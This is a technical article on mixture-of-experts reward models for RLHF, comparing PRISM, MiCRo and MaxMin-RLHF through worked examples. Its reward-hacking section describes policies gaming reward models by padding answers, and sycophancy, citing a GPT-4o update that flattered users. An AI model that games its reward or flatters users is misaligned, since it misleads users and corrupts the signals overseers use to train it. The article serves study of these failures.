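# Mixture-of-experts reward models with uncertainty estimates for reinforcement learning from human feedback

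## Reward models, preference comparisons and reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on qualities that no automatic check can measure. People compare answers, developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The usual reward model gives each answer a single number. A mixture-of-experts reward model with uncertainty estimates instead gives a probability distribution over scores, built from several components called experts, each with its own mean and spread. Unlike a single number, the distribution can show how far people's standards differ and how reliable the score is for a particular answer. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues,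 2026) combines these parts in one design and illustrates it with a request for a dark joke, where response A is funny but risky and response B is safe but dull.

### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, since most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small head that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score.

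The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two jokes, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of their difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.45, or 0.69. Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probabilities. A choice of A adds 0.37 to this loss, while the less probable choice of B adds 1.17 and causes a larger adjustment to the network. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69. A raw score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same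 prompt.

A single score also can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. Under this formula, if a share q of annotators prefers A, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.41 for a 60–40 split and zero for an even one. If half the annotators love dark humour and the other half find it offensive, the fitted difference between a response that uses it and one that doesn't is zero, the same as if every annotator were indifferent and chose at random. Zhou and colleagues object that a reward model of this kind approximates an "average annotator" who may not represent any actual group.

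In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains to earn high reward. Its training objective has two terms:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model from the first step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula. If the reference model produces both jokes equally often and A scores 0.8 higher than B, the best policy makes A about five times as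 likely as B when β is 0.5, but only one and a half times as likely when β is 2. In practice, developers approach this optimum gradually with algorithms such as PPO, which limits the size of each update, or GRPO, which scores several responses to one prompt and compares each with the group's average.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers can use the result directly as a training reward. Liu and colleagues regard such verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a checker measures only a narrow part of quality and cannot assess tone, style or whether a joke is funny.

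### Reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when its reward-model score rises while true quality stays the same or falls. A reward model may be accurate on average over the pairs that annotators compared and still overrate a few odd answers, and a search for high scores tends to find them. Training makes this worse by changing what the policy writes. Liu and colleagues point out that the policy can move towards answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. On these out-of-distribution answers, the reward model's measured accuracy is a poor guide to its errors. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, even on held-out prompts, but the score no longer reflects what users want.

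Length is the most familiar example of reward hacking. Raters often mistake a long answer for a thorough one, the reward model learns the correlation, and the policy learns to pad its answers. Policies learn to agree with the user in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the effect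 of the ratings cannot be isolated, but the episode shows that the usual measurements can look good while behaviour gets worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the standard curve for reward model overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both models. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell.

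Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and fitted a formula for each optimisation method. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula is R = d(a − b·d). For reinforcement learning, it is R = d(a − b·log d). The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. A proxy with a smaller b degrades more slowly, so it allows more optimisation before quality starts to fall. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

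Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere. If quality and noise vary equally, a proxy gain of 2 brings an expected true gain of 1, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Because the measured gold score did fall, the proxy's errors must depart from that pattern, for instance by being larger on some kinds of answer than on others. An uncertainty estimate for each answer could change the ranking of answers, but a uniform allowance for error would not help, since subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking as it was.

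Lambert calls the KL penalty the main safeguard in practice. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup it acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the initial policy, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. Still, the finding is plausible because the penalty depends only on the policy's distance from the reference model, not on how reliable the reward model is at that distance.

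In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey evidence of the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and in methods that only select among finished answers. They call the eventual decline a structural guarantee of optimising a compressed objective. That seems too strong, because a proxy with uniform Gaussian noise is also imperfect but produces no decline. Still, the pattern is well supported as a description of what trained reward models tend to do.

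Collecting more comparisons may bring only slow improvement. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. They then repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward followed √log M closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, against 0.571 for a straight line in M), though log M fitted that proxy's results almost as well. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M rises by only about 40 per cent. The experiment selected and reweighted sampled answers, without training a policy or using human labels, so the exact law may not carry over to full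 RLHF. If a similar law does hold there, that is a good reason to get more out of existing comparisons.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) applies the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to reward models. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data that more data of the same kind would not remove. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a risky joke and 40 per cent a safe one, another thousand annotators from the same population will leave the split near 60–40. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the comparisons contain no jokes in Welsh, the reward model's score for a Welsh joke is largely a guess, even if Welsh speakers would readily agree about the joke. A few hundred labelled examples could fix this.

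A prediction of 0.5 can come from either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *AERO* (2026) separates the two by taking several plausible models and subtracting the average uncertainty within each model from the total uncertainty of their pooled prediction. If two models each give joke A a probability of 0.5, the pooled prediction and each model alone have an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is zero, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model instead gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the pooled prediction is still 0.5, with 1 bit of entropy, but each model alone has only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits measure the models' disagreement, which is the epistemic part.

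The distinction matters for reward hacking because the two kinds of uncertainty may need different treatment. A natural defence is pessimism, which lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Penalising epistemic uncertainty discourages the policy from producing responses whose scores are unreliable, but penalising aleatoric uncertainty would also lower the reward for the dark joke merely because people's tastes differ. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses both kinds to adjust its scores, on the assumption that disagreement among annotators is also a sign of a badly specified objective. Researchers also use the terms differently. Zhou and colleagues apply "epistemic" to hesitant judgements that stem from ambiguity as well as from lack of expertise, although ambiguity in the labels is usually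 classed as aleatoric.

### What "mixture of experts" means

In PRISM and similar reward models, the mixture is at the output. Each expert k is usually a small head on a shared network. For prompt x and response y it reports a mean score μₖ and a variance σₖ², which together define a bell curve, and the reward is a weighted sum of these curves:

p(r | x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · N(μₖ(x, y), σₖ²(x, y))

The weights wₖ sum to one and come from a router, a small network that takes the prompt as input. The mixture of Gaussians can have several peaks, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate with both a high and a low peak, rather than a single middling score.

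Engineers more often use "mixture of experts" for the internal layers of large language models such as Mixtral 8x7B, where each layer contains several parallel blocks and a gate saves computation by sending each token through only a few of them. The blocks do not represent different opinions about quality, and a reward model built on such a network can still give a single number per answer. The phrase can also describe a system that chooses among complete reward models, one for each kind of prompt. Hahami and colleagues mention a related system that passes a case to a stronger language model acting as judge when the reward model is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues use the term for a mixture at the output when they describe their competitor MiCRo, which weights several scoring heads according to context.

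In the dark joke example, suppose a humour expert gives A a mean of 2.0 and B a mean of 0.2, both with small variances, while a safety expert gives A −1.0 and B 1.0, both with large variances. (PRISM fits its variances to the same comparisons as its means; other methods take the spread from an ensemble of several reward models trained for the same task.) For a request for dark humour, the router gives the humour expert a weight of 0.8 and the safety expert 0.2. A's reward distribution then has a tall, narrow peak at 2.0 and a low, broad one at −1.0, with an overall mean of 1.4, against 0.36 for B. If the user had asked for something to read to a primary-school class, the router might have reversed the weights, and B would lead by 0.84 to −0.4. Policy training needs one number per response, so another rule converts each distribution into an effective reward, for example by subtracting a penalty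 for variance from the mean. GRPO then raises the probability of responses whose effective reward is above their group's average. If the penalty is large enough, a response with a high but uncertain score will lose to one with a slightly lower but more certain score.

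## Learning several reward functions from one pool of comparisons

Developers who want a separate reward function for each way of judging jokes usually have only one pool of comparisons, with no record of the standard behind each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It affects the labels but is not included in the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or a passing lapse of judgement.

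### What a single score averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. The result comes from the condition for the best fit. Leaving out a small regularisation term, every response a must satisfy

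Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a preferred to c)

where σ is the logistic function and c runs over the other responses. The left side adds up the wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up its actual wins. The totals have to agree, but the individual pairs don't.

Now the annotators also compare a harmless pun, C, with the risky joke A and the dull joke B. Half of them rank the jokes A, C, B, and the other half, who dislike dark humour, rank them C, B, A. A therefore wins half its comparisons with each of the others, and C always beats B. The best single set of scores is about 0.76 for C, 0 for A and −0.76 for B, which predicts that C beats A 68 per cent of the time and B 82 per cent of the time. These predictions average 75 per cent, which matches C's average win rate, but the actual rates are 50 per cent against A and 100 per cent against B. If people had compared only A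 and B, the average would have covered a single pair, and the model could have matched the 50–50 split exactly.

Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users who are mostly well off and have no use for information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information has a value of 10 for the 20 per cent of users who need it and −1 for the rest, whose attention it wastes, its average value is 1.2. But it loses 80 per cent of its comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it lower. Rankings by Borda count and by average value agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

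They also measured the effect on real labels. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 per cent of these prompts, the combined model for 25.1 per cent, and the harmlessness model for 3.7 per cent, though the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model's training data included many labels against harmful answers but did not indicate when harmlessness should decide the ranking.

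### Dividing the credit

A mixture gives each expert its own scores. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, write the probability of a choice as

P(A preferred to B | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B))

and train the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The formula averages the experts' probabilities. Averaging their scores first would produce another single score, and the model would be an ordinary Bradley-Terry model again.

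Let pₖ be the probability that expert k gave to the choice an annotator actually made. The expert's share of the credit for that comparison is

cₖ = wₖpₖ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ

Suppose an annotator picks the risky joke, and two equally weighted experts gave that choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The mixture's probability is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, so the experts' shares are 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 and 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. Training an expert alone would push its score difference by 1 − pₖ, which is 0.1 for the first expert and 0.7 for the second. Training the mixture multiplies each push by the expert's share, which gives 0.075 and 0.175. The second expert still moves further than the first, but only a quarter as far as it would if trained alone.

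When another annotator picks the safe joke, the experts' probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, and the shares become 0.125 and 0.875. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of both choices, and developers refit each expert to every comparison, weighted by its share of that comparison. The first expert now gives the risky joke a probability of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.125), or 0.86, and the second gives it 0.22. After further rounds, these probabilities settle near 0.82 and 0.18, whereas a single expert would end at 0.5. Statisticians call this method of repeatedly computing shares and refitting expectation–maximisation, or EM. Gradient training uses the same shares but takes smaller steps.

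In this example the experts disagreed from the start, and the updates only preserved the disagreement. If they start at 0.55 and 0.45, the shares are also 0.55 and 0.45, and refitting returns the same two numbers. When there is only one kind of comparison and each label is credited separately, the updates cannot make the experts disagree more.

Knowing who made each choice changes this. Suppose half the annotators always pick the risky joke, the other half always pick the safe one, and each makes ten comparisons. If all ten of a person's choices must be split between the experts in the same proportions, the small initial difference between the experts compounds. For someone who always picks the risky joke, the odds in favour of the first expert are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so the experts' shares are 0.88 and 0.12. Refitting then moves the experts' probabilities of picking the risky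 joke to 0.88 and 0.12, and after one more round the separation is almost complete.

### Grouping by annotator or by prompt

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this information about annotators and replaces the shares with hard clustering. Its algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest product of probabilities across all of that annotator's choices, then refits each model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it. It then trains the policy to raise the expected reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

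The method was tested on simulated users, with GPT-4 playing people from two groups with opposed tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model did reasonably well, with accuracies of 67 and 70 per cent. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. On all three datasets, clustering put every simulated user in the right group after four rounds. On one dataset, the final policy beat the original model in 60 per cent of comparisons judged by the smaller group's standard, against 52 per cent for a policy trained on a single reward from an even mix of users. The test used only 50 prompts, and real annotators are unlikely to fall into two such distinct groups.

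MiCRo does not use annotator identities. Its first stage trains several linear heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, together with a router that weights the heads according to the prompt. This dependence on the prompt gives the heads another way to separate. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on requests for stand-up comedy and give the chosen jokes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Their shares of the credit are then 0.65 and 0.35. Training moves the weights towards these shares, so the first head gets more of the credit on similar prompts, fits them better and gains still more weight. Linearity also helps the heads separate, because each must apply one simple rule to many prompts, so two heads can fit a pattern of labels that one cannot.

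The same feedback could let one expert take over everything. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues add an entropy term to the loss:

α · Σₖ wₖ(x) log wₖ(x), with α = 0.5

With two experts, the entropy term is −0.35 when the weights are even and zero when one expert has all the weight, so concentrating the weight lowers the total loss only if predictions improve enough to offset the increase in this term. For the comparison to which the experts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, maximizing the likelihood alone would give the first expert a weight of 1. Adding the entropy term lowers the best weight to about 0.82.

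The entropy term has the drawback of pulling the weights towards equality on every prompt, including prompts for which one standard should clearly dominate. A term that balanced the experts' average use over the whole dataset would keep one expert from dominating overall while still allowing unequal weights on individual prompts. The entropy term also does not make the experts differ, because equal weights maximize the entropy even when the heads are identical.

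In the first stage of PRISM, Zhou and colleagues instead fix all the weights at the same value and leave the router for later. To break the symmetry between heads, they initialise the weight vectors for the mean scores at right angles to one another and let each expert's variance affect how much it learns from a comparison.

Both the MiCRo and PRISM papers use a "static mixture" with fixed weights as a baseline and describe it as the approach of MaxMin-RLHF. This is misleading because the baseline treats each comparison separately, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues keep all of one person's choices together, which is what lets their method separate groups. A poor result for the static mixture is therefore weak evidence about how MaxMin-RLHF would perform with annotator identities.

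### What MiCRo's lower bound measures

Shen and colleagues support the mixture with a theorem. If the population consists of K groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, then any single reward function r has a prediction loss of at least

L(r) ≥ 2ρK · E[Varₖ(p̄ₖ)] + H

Here ρ is a lower limit on every group's share of the population. For each prompt, p̄ₖ is the average probability that group k prefers the first of two responses, and the variance measures how much these averages differ between groups. The expectation is over prompts. In the proof, H is the average uncertainty that remains about a label once the annotator's group is known. The paper concludes that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error, however flexible its reward function is.

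We can test that conclusion on the earlier example, in which two groups of equal size prefer the risky joke, always listed first, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The variance of these probabilities is 0.09 and 2ρK is 2, so the first term is 0.18. H is the average of the entropies of the two groups' choices, 0.325 and 0.611, which is 0.468, so the bound is 0.18 + 0.468 = 0.648.

A single Bradley-Terry model can match the population's overall probability of 0.6 with a score difference of 0.41. Its loss is 0.673, which satisfies the bound. A mixture with both groups' scores and weights exactly right also predicts ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.3 = 0.6, so it has the same loss. Only a model given the annotator's group could reach a loss of 0.468.

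The proof splits the loss into H and the divergence between each group's probability and the model's prediction, then bounds the divergence from below with standard inequalities. It never uses the fact that the prediction comes from a difference between two scores, so the bound holds for any prediction made without knowing the group, including one from MiCRo's own mixture. The bound measures the extra loss from not knowing which group gave the label, which is not a reason to prefer several scores to one.

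A second problem is that the theorem assumes both responses are drawn independently from the same language model. Swapping them changes a group's preference probability from p to 1 − p, and both orders are equally likely, so every group's average over such pairs is exactly one half. The variance between groups is then zero, however sharply they disagree, and only H remains. The bound is informative only if something fixes the order of the responses, as listing the risky joke first did above.

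A single score falls short in the three-joke example, where no set of scores reproduces all the choices but two groups with opposed rankings do. It can also fail when a simple head has to apply the same rule across many prompts. Separate experts are also useful if the prompt or added context later indicates which standard the user wants, which MiCRo's router is meant to infer. These are better reasons for a mixture than the theorem, but they assume that training finds the right groups. Theoretical results are mixed on whether pooled comparisons can reveal those groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden annotator types, while *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that two groups are almost always identifiable if people compare every pair among five or more items.

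### Do the experts specialise?

The main evidence comes from two datasets, each with only two responses per prompt. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built the first, RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"), for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. Each entry has two responses and two criteria that favour different responses. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion asks for nutritional and historical facts and the other for the effect on the food industry. There are 10,167 paired samples in the training set and 1,000 in the test set. Without the criteria, the nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested chose the right response between 49 and 52 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset and people checked only small samples, although Shen and colleagues describe the labels as human. The people checking agreed with 97 per cent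 of the labels in a sample of 100 that used the short criteria.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 human raters in the United States. The dataset has 10,681 prompts, and at least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team then removed much of the disagreement by keeping the three ratings that agreed most and dropping prompts on which the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In doing so, they discarded about half of all annotations. This filtering makes sense for training an ordinary reward model, but it leaves little evidence of groups of people with different tastes.

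Shen and colleagues produced conflicting labels by comparing the responses in each pair on one attribute at a time. If response A was more correct and response B more verbose, the pair could enter the pool twice, once with A as the winner and once with B. They dropped ties, removed from the training set the pairs on which all attributes agreed, and mixed the rest without indicating which attribute had decided each one. This produced about 23,500 training comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. Zhou and colleagues also train on these two datasets to simulate inconsistent annotators. The hidden context in these experiments is therefore the attribute that decided each comparison, and the experts represent criteria more than groups of people.

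On RPR, the experts do separate. One MiCRo head picks the right response for every test pair on clarity but for only 35 per cent of those on humour. Another gets 28 per cent on clarity and 95 per cent on humour. A score well below 50 per cent shows that the head consistently applies a standard that conflicts with the one being tested. Zhou and colleagues find the same pattern in PRISM's experts, which form two groups with strong negative rank correlations between them. These results show that training can find a strong conflict without a label naming it. However, RPR was designed around reversals, so ordinary comparisons may not contain conflicts this clear.

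On HelpSteer2, PRISM's experts form clusters with positive correlations. One reason to expect this is that correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness ratings, so an expert that learns one has almost learned the other. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so an expert can more easily learn it separately. MiCRo's five heads show a similar split. Three score 81 to 83 per cent on helpfulness, while the other two score only 64 to 66 per cent on helpfulness but score highest on verbosity, at 92 to 93 per cent.

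After training, Zhou and colleagues looked at the attributes on which each of PRISM's eight heads did best and gave the heads roles:

| Head | Strongest attributes | Assigned group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Complexity, verbosity | Subjective |
| 2 | Helpfulness, correctness, factual accuracy | Objective |
| 3 | Helpfulness, coherence, clarity, user-friendliness, factual accuracy | Objective |
| 4 | Creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity | Subjective |
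| 5 | Correctness, clarity, rigour, user-friendliness, teaching value, factual accuracy | Consensus |
| 6 | Creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity, humour | Subjective |
| 7 | Coherence, clarity, rigour, factual accuracy | Objective |

Heads 0 and 1 have identical descriptions, and heads 4 and 6 differ only in humour, so the eight experts have learned perhaps four or five distinct standards. The "consensus" head is strong on much the same attributes as the objective heads, so its label may come more from its steady performance than from a different standard. The first stage of training used no attribute names, so the broad split between creative and factual heads is a real finding. The finer roles are less certain, because the researchers chose them after seeing the results, using the same attributes that had generated the training labels. Repeating the training from several random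 starts would show whether the same roles reappear.

Zhou and colleagues also compared versions with 4, 8 and 12 experts. With more experts, individual heads became better at particular attributes, but the router became harder to train and overall accuracy fell slightly with 12. All three versions beat a single Bradley-Terry head on RPR, HelpSteer2 and the general benchmark RewardBench. Shen and colleagues found that too few heads hurt MiCRo, while extra heads did little harm in the first stage because they tended to receive low weights. They suggest training many heads and then merging those whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

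## Giving each expert a variance

MiCRo's experts each give a response a single score. PRISM's experts also give a standard deviation for that score, so two experts can rank the jokes in the same order while one predicts the annotators' choices much less confidently. Zhou and colleagues want the deviation to show how reliable the score is and to protect the expert during training by reducing what it learns from comparisons that don't fit its standard. The first stage of training produces both, before there is a router.

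This stage starts from GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had already trained as a reward model. Zhou and colleagues freeze its weights. For each prompt and response the frozen model produces a vector h, and every expert reads that vector through two small heads:

μₖ = uₖ · h

σₖ = 0.3 + 4.7 × logistic(vₖ · h + bₖ)

The first is an ordinary linear scoring head. The second also starts with a linear function of h, but Zhou and colleagues then use the logistic function to keep the deviation between 0.3 and 5.0 for numerical stability. Training adjusts only u, v and b. The comparisons come from HelpSteer2, RPR and Preference-700K, a general collection that pools several public datasets of chosen and rejected answers. The first stage makes two passes over its data.

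### From two bell curves to one probability

Each expert treats the reward of a response as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the difference between the two draws is also normal, with

mean gap m = μ(w) − μ(l)

summed variance s² = σ(w)² + σ(l)²

The variances add because the model assumes that the two draws are independent, which is doubtful for two answers to the same prompt. An expert that is inaccurate on the topic may score both answers too high. That shared error would cancel in the difference between the scores, so the summed variance can overstate the uncertainty about which answer is better.

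Since the difference in reward is now random, PRISM needs the average of the Bradley-Terry model's logistic function over all the values the difference can take. Averaging pulls the probability towards one half. If the difference is equally likely to be 4 or 0, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.5, which average 0.74. With the same mean difference of 2 but no uncertainty, the probability would be 0.88.

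The average has no exact formula when the difference is normally distributed. PRISM uses an approximation that MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, proposed in 1992 for neural networks with uncertain weights. The appendix of *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives it by swapping the logistic function for Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, and back again. Near zero, the two functions are close to straight lines:

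logistic(t) ≈ ½ + t/4

Φ(t) ≈ ½ + t/√(2π)

The slopes agree if the input to Φ is first multiplied by √(π/8), or about 0.63. The logistic function is therefore close to the cumulative distribution of a normal variable with variance 8/π. Averaging that function over another normal variable is easy, because the sum of two independent normal variables is normal and its variance is the sum of theirs. The result is Φ(m/√(8/π + s²)). Replacing Φ with the logistic function again gives

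P ≈ logistic(m/S), where S = √(1 + (π/8)s²)

The approximation is good enough for this purpose because the logistic function and its matched normal curve never differ by more than 0.02, according to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021). The last swap isn't strictly needed, since computers can evaluate Φ, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference* reports that it makes the overall result more accurate, perhaps because the logistic function has thicker tails. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) matches the curves' variances instead of their slopes at zero, which replaces π/8 (0.39) with 3/π² (0.30).

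In the dark joke example, the humour expert gives the risky joke a mean of 2.0 and the safe one 0.2. With standard deviations of 0.3, S is 1.03, and the expert gives a probability of 0.85 that the risky joke is chosen. The safety expert gives the risky joke a mean of −1.0 and the safe one 1.0. With standard deviations of 2, S is 2.04, and the probability that the risky joke is chosen is 0.27, compared with 0.12 without the variances.

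The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model, or PURM, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), gives each response a single normal distribution, with no mixture. Its likelihood is the same average of the logistic function, but PURM estimates that average by Monte Carlo sampling. It draws many differences from the normal distribution, applies the logistic function to each and takes the mean. Writing each draw as m plus s times a standard normal number lets gradients reach both the means and the variances. The sampling takes little compute because the language model runs only once per response, but it adds noise. For the safety expert above, the logistic values have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the typical error is 0.03 with 100 draws and 0.02 with about 250. PURM's estimate approaches the exact average as the number of draws grows, while PRISM's formula has a small fixed error and no noise.

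A more important difference between PRISM and other uses of MacKay's formula is the source of the variance. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) applies the formula to items with uncertain skill levels, to avoid a separate simulation for each possible outcome of each pair. There, as in MacKay's work, the variance is calculated from the uncertainty that the data leave about the model's parameters. In PRISM, the network outputs the variance, and training sets it to whatever value best fits the labels. Zhou and colleagues call this variance epistemic, while *RewardUQ* classifies variances learned in this way as aleatoric.

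### What one comparison changes

For a single expert, the loss on a comparison is −log P. Its derivative with respect to the ratio m/S is −(1 − P), just as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The chain rule then gives the direction in which gradient descent moves the gap and the summed variance:

change in m ∝ (1 − P)/S

change in s² ∝ −(1 − P) · (π/8) · m/(2S³)

The first expression is always positive, so training raises the chosen response's mean relative to the other's. The sign of the second depends on m, which is positive if the expert ranked the pair correctly, so that the variance shrinks, and negative if it ranked the pair wrongly, so that the variance grows. Zhou and colleagues describe this growth as the expert "admitting ignorance" on conflicting data.

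A larger variance reduces the loss on a wrong ranking and increases it on a right one. For a gap of 3 in either direction, raising both deviations from 0.3 to 5.0 lowers the loss on a wrong ranking from 2.95 to 1.08 and raises the loss on a right ranking from 0.05 to 0.42. At this gap, the larger deviations give a lower average loss once more than about 16 per cent of rankings are wrong. Only the sum of the two responses' variances enters the formula, so a wrong ranking raises both deviations, whichever response the expert misjudged.

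When annotators disagree about the same pair, their labels produce updates that partly cancel. If a share q of annotators prefers the first response and the expert predicts P, the factor 1 − P in both expressions becomes q − P. An expert that predicts 0.87 for a 60–40 split will therefore reduce its reward gap and increase its variance. Both changes stop when P reaches 0.6, regardless of how much each contributed.

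### Does the variance act as a gate?

Zhou and colleagues call the factor 1/S a "reliability gate". They argue that 1/S approaches zero as the variance grows, so an uncertain expert learns little from a comparison even when its prediction is badly wrong. They include a diagram that marks the uncertain expert's gradient as blocked.

The limits on the deviation prevent that. The factor is 0.97 when both responses have a deviation of 0.3 and 0.22 when both have 5.0, so the gate never closes. The factor may also rarely come near 0.22. Zhou and colleagues plot average uncertainties for their test sets on a scale that ends at 0.45. Deviations of 0.45 give a factor of 0.93, or 0.86 if the plotted values are variances.

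A larger variance changes the factor 1/S and also brings P closer to one half, which changes 1 − P. The table shows the whole step on the gap, (1 − P)/S, when both responses have the same deviation.

| Deviation | Factor 1/S | Step, ranked rightly (m = 3) | Step, tied (m = 0) | Step, ranked wrongly (m = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.050 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.054 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
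| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 2.4 | 0.43 | 0.093 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 5.0 | 0.22 | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

For a pair that the expert already ranks correctly by a wide margin, more variance makes the step larger. The step nearly doubles by a deviation of 2.4 and is still 1.5 times its original size at 5.0. For a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin, the step falls to about a sixth of its original size. The variance therefore reduces the influence of labels that contradict the expert. This helps if those labels are mistakes or reflect another standard, but it slows the expert's correction if the expert is wrong.

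The claim is better supported when the step is measured by its effect on m/S, because a wider distribution needs a larger change in the gap to move the probability by the same amount. By this measure, the step for the correctly ranked pair shrinks overall, from 0.049 at a deviation of 0.3 to 0.017 at 5.0. So an expert with large variances changes its predictions more slowly, even though its mean scores may move faster.

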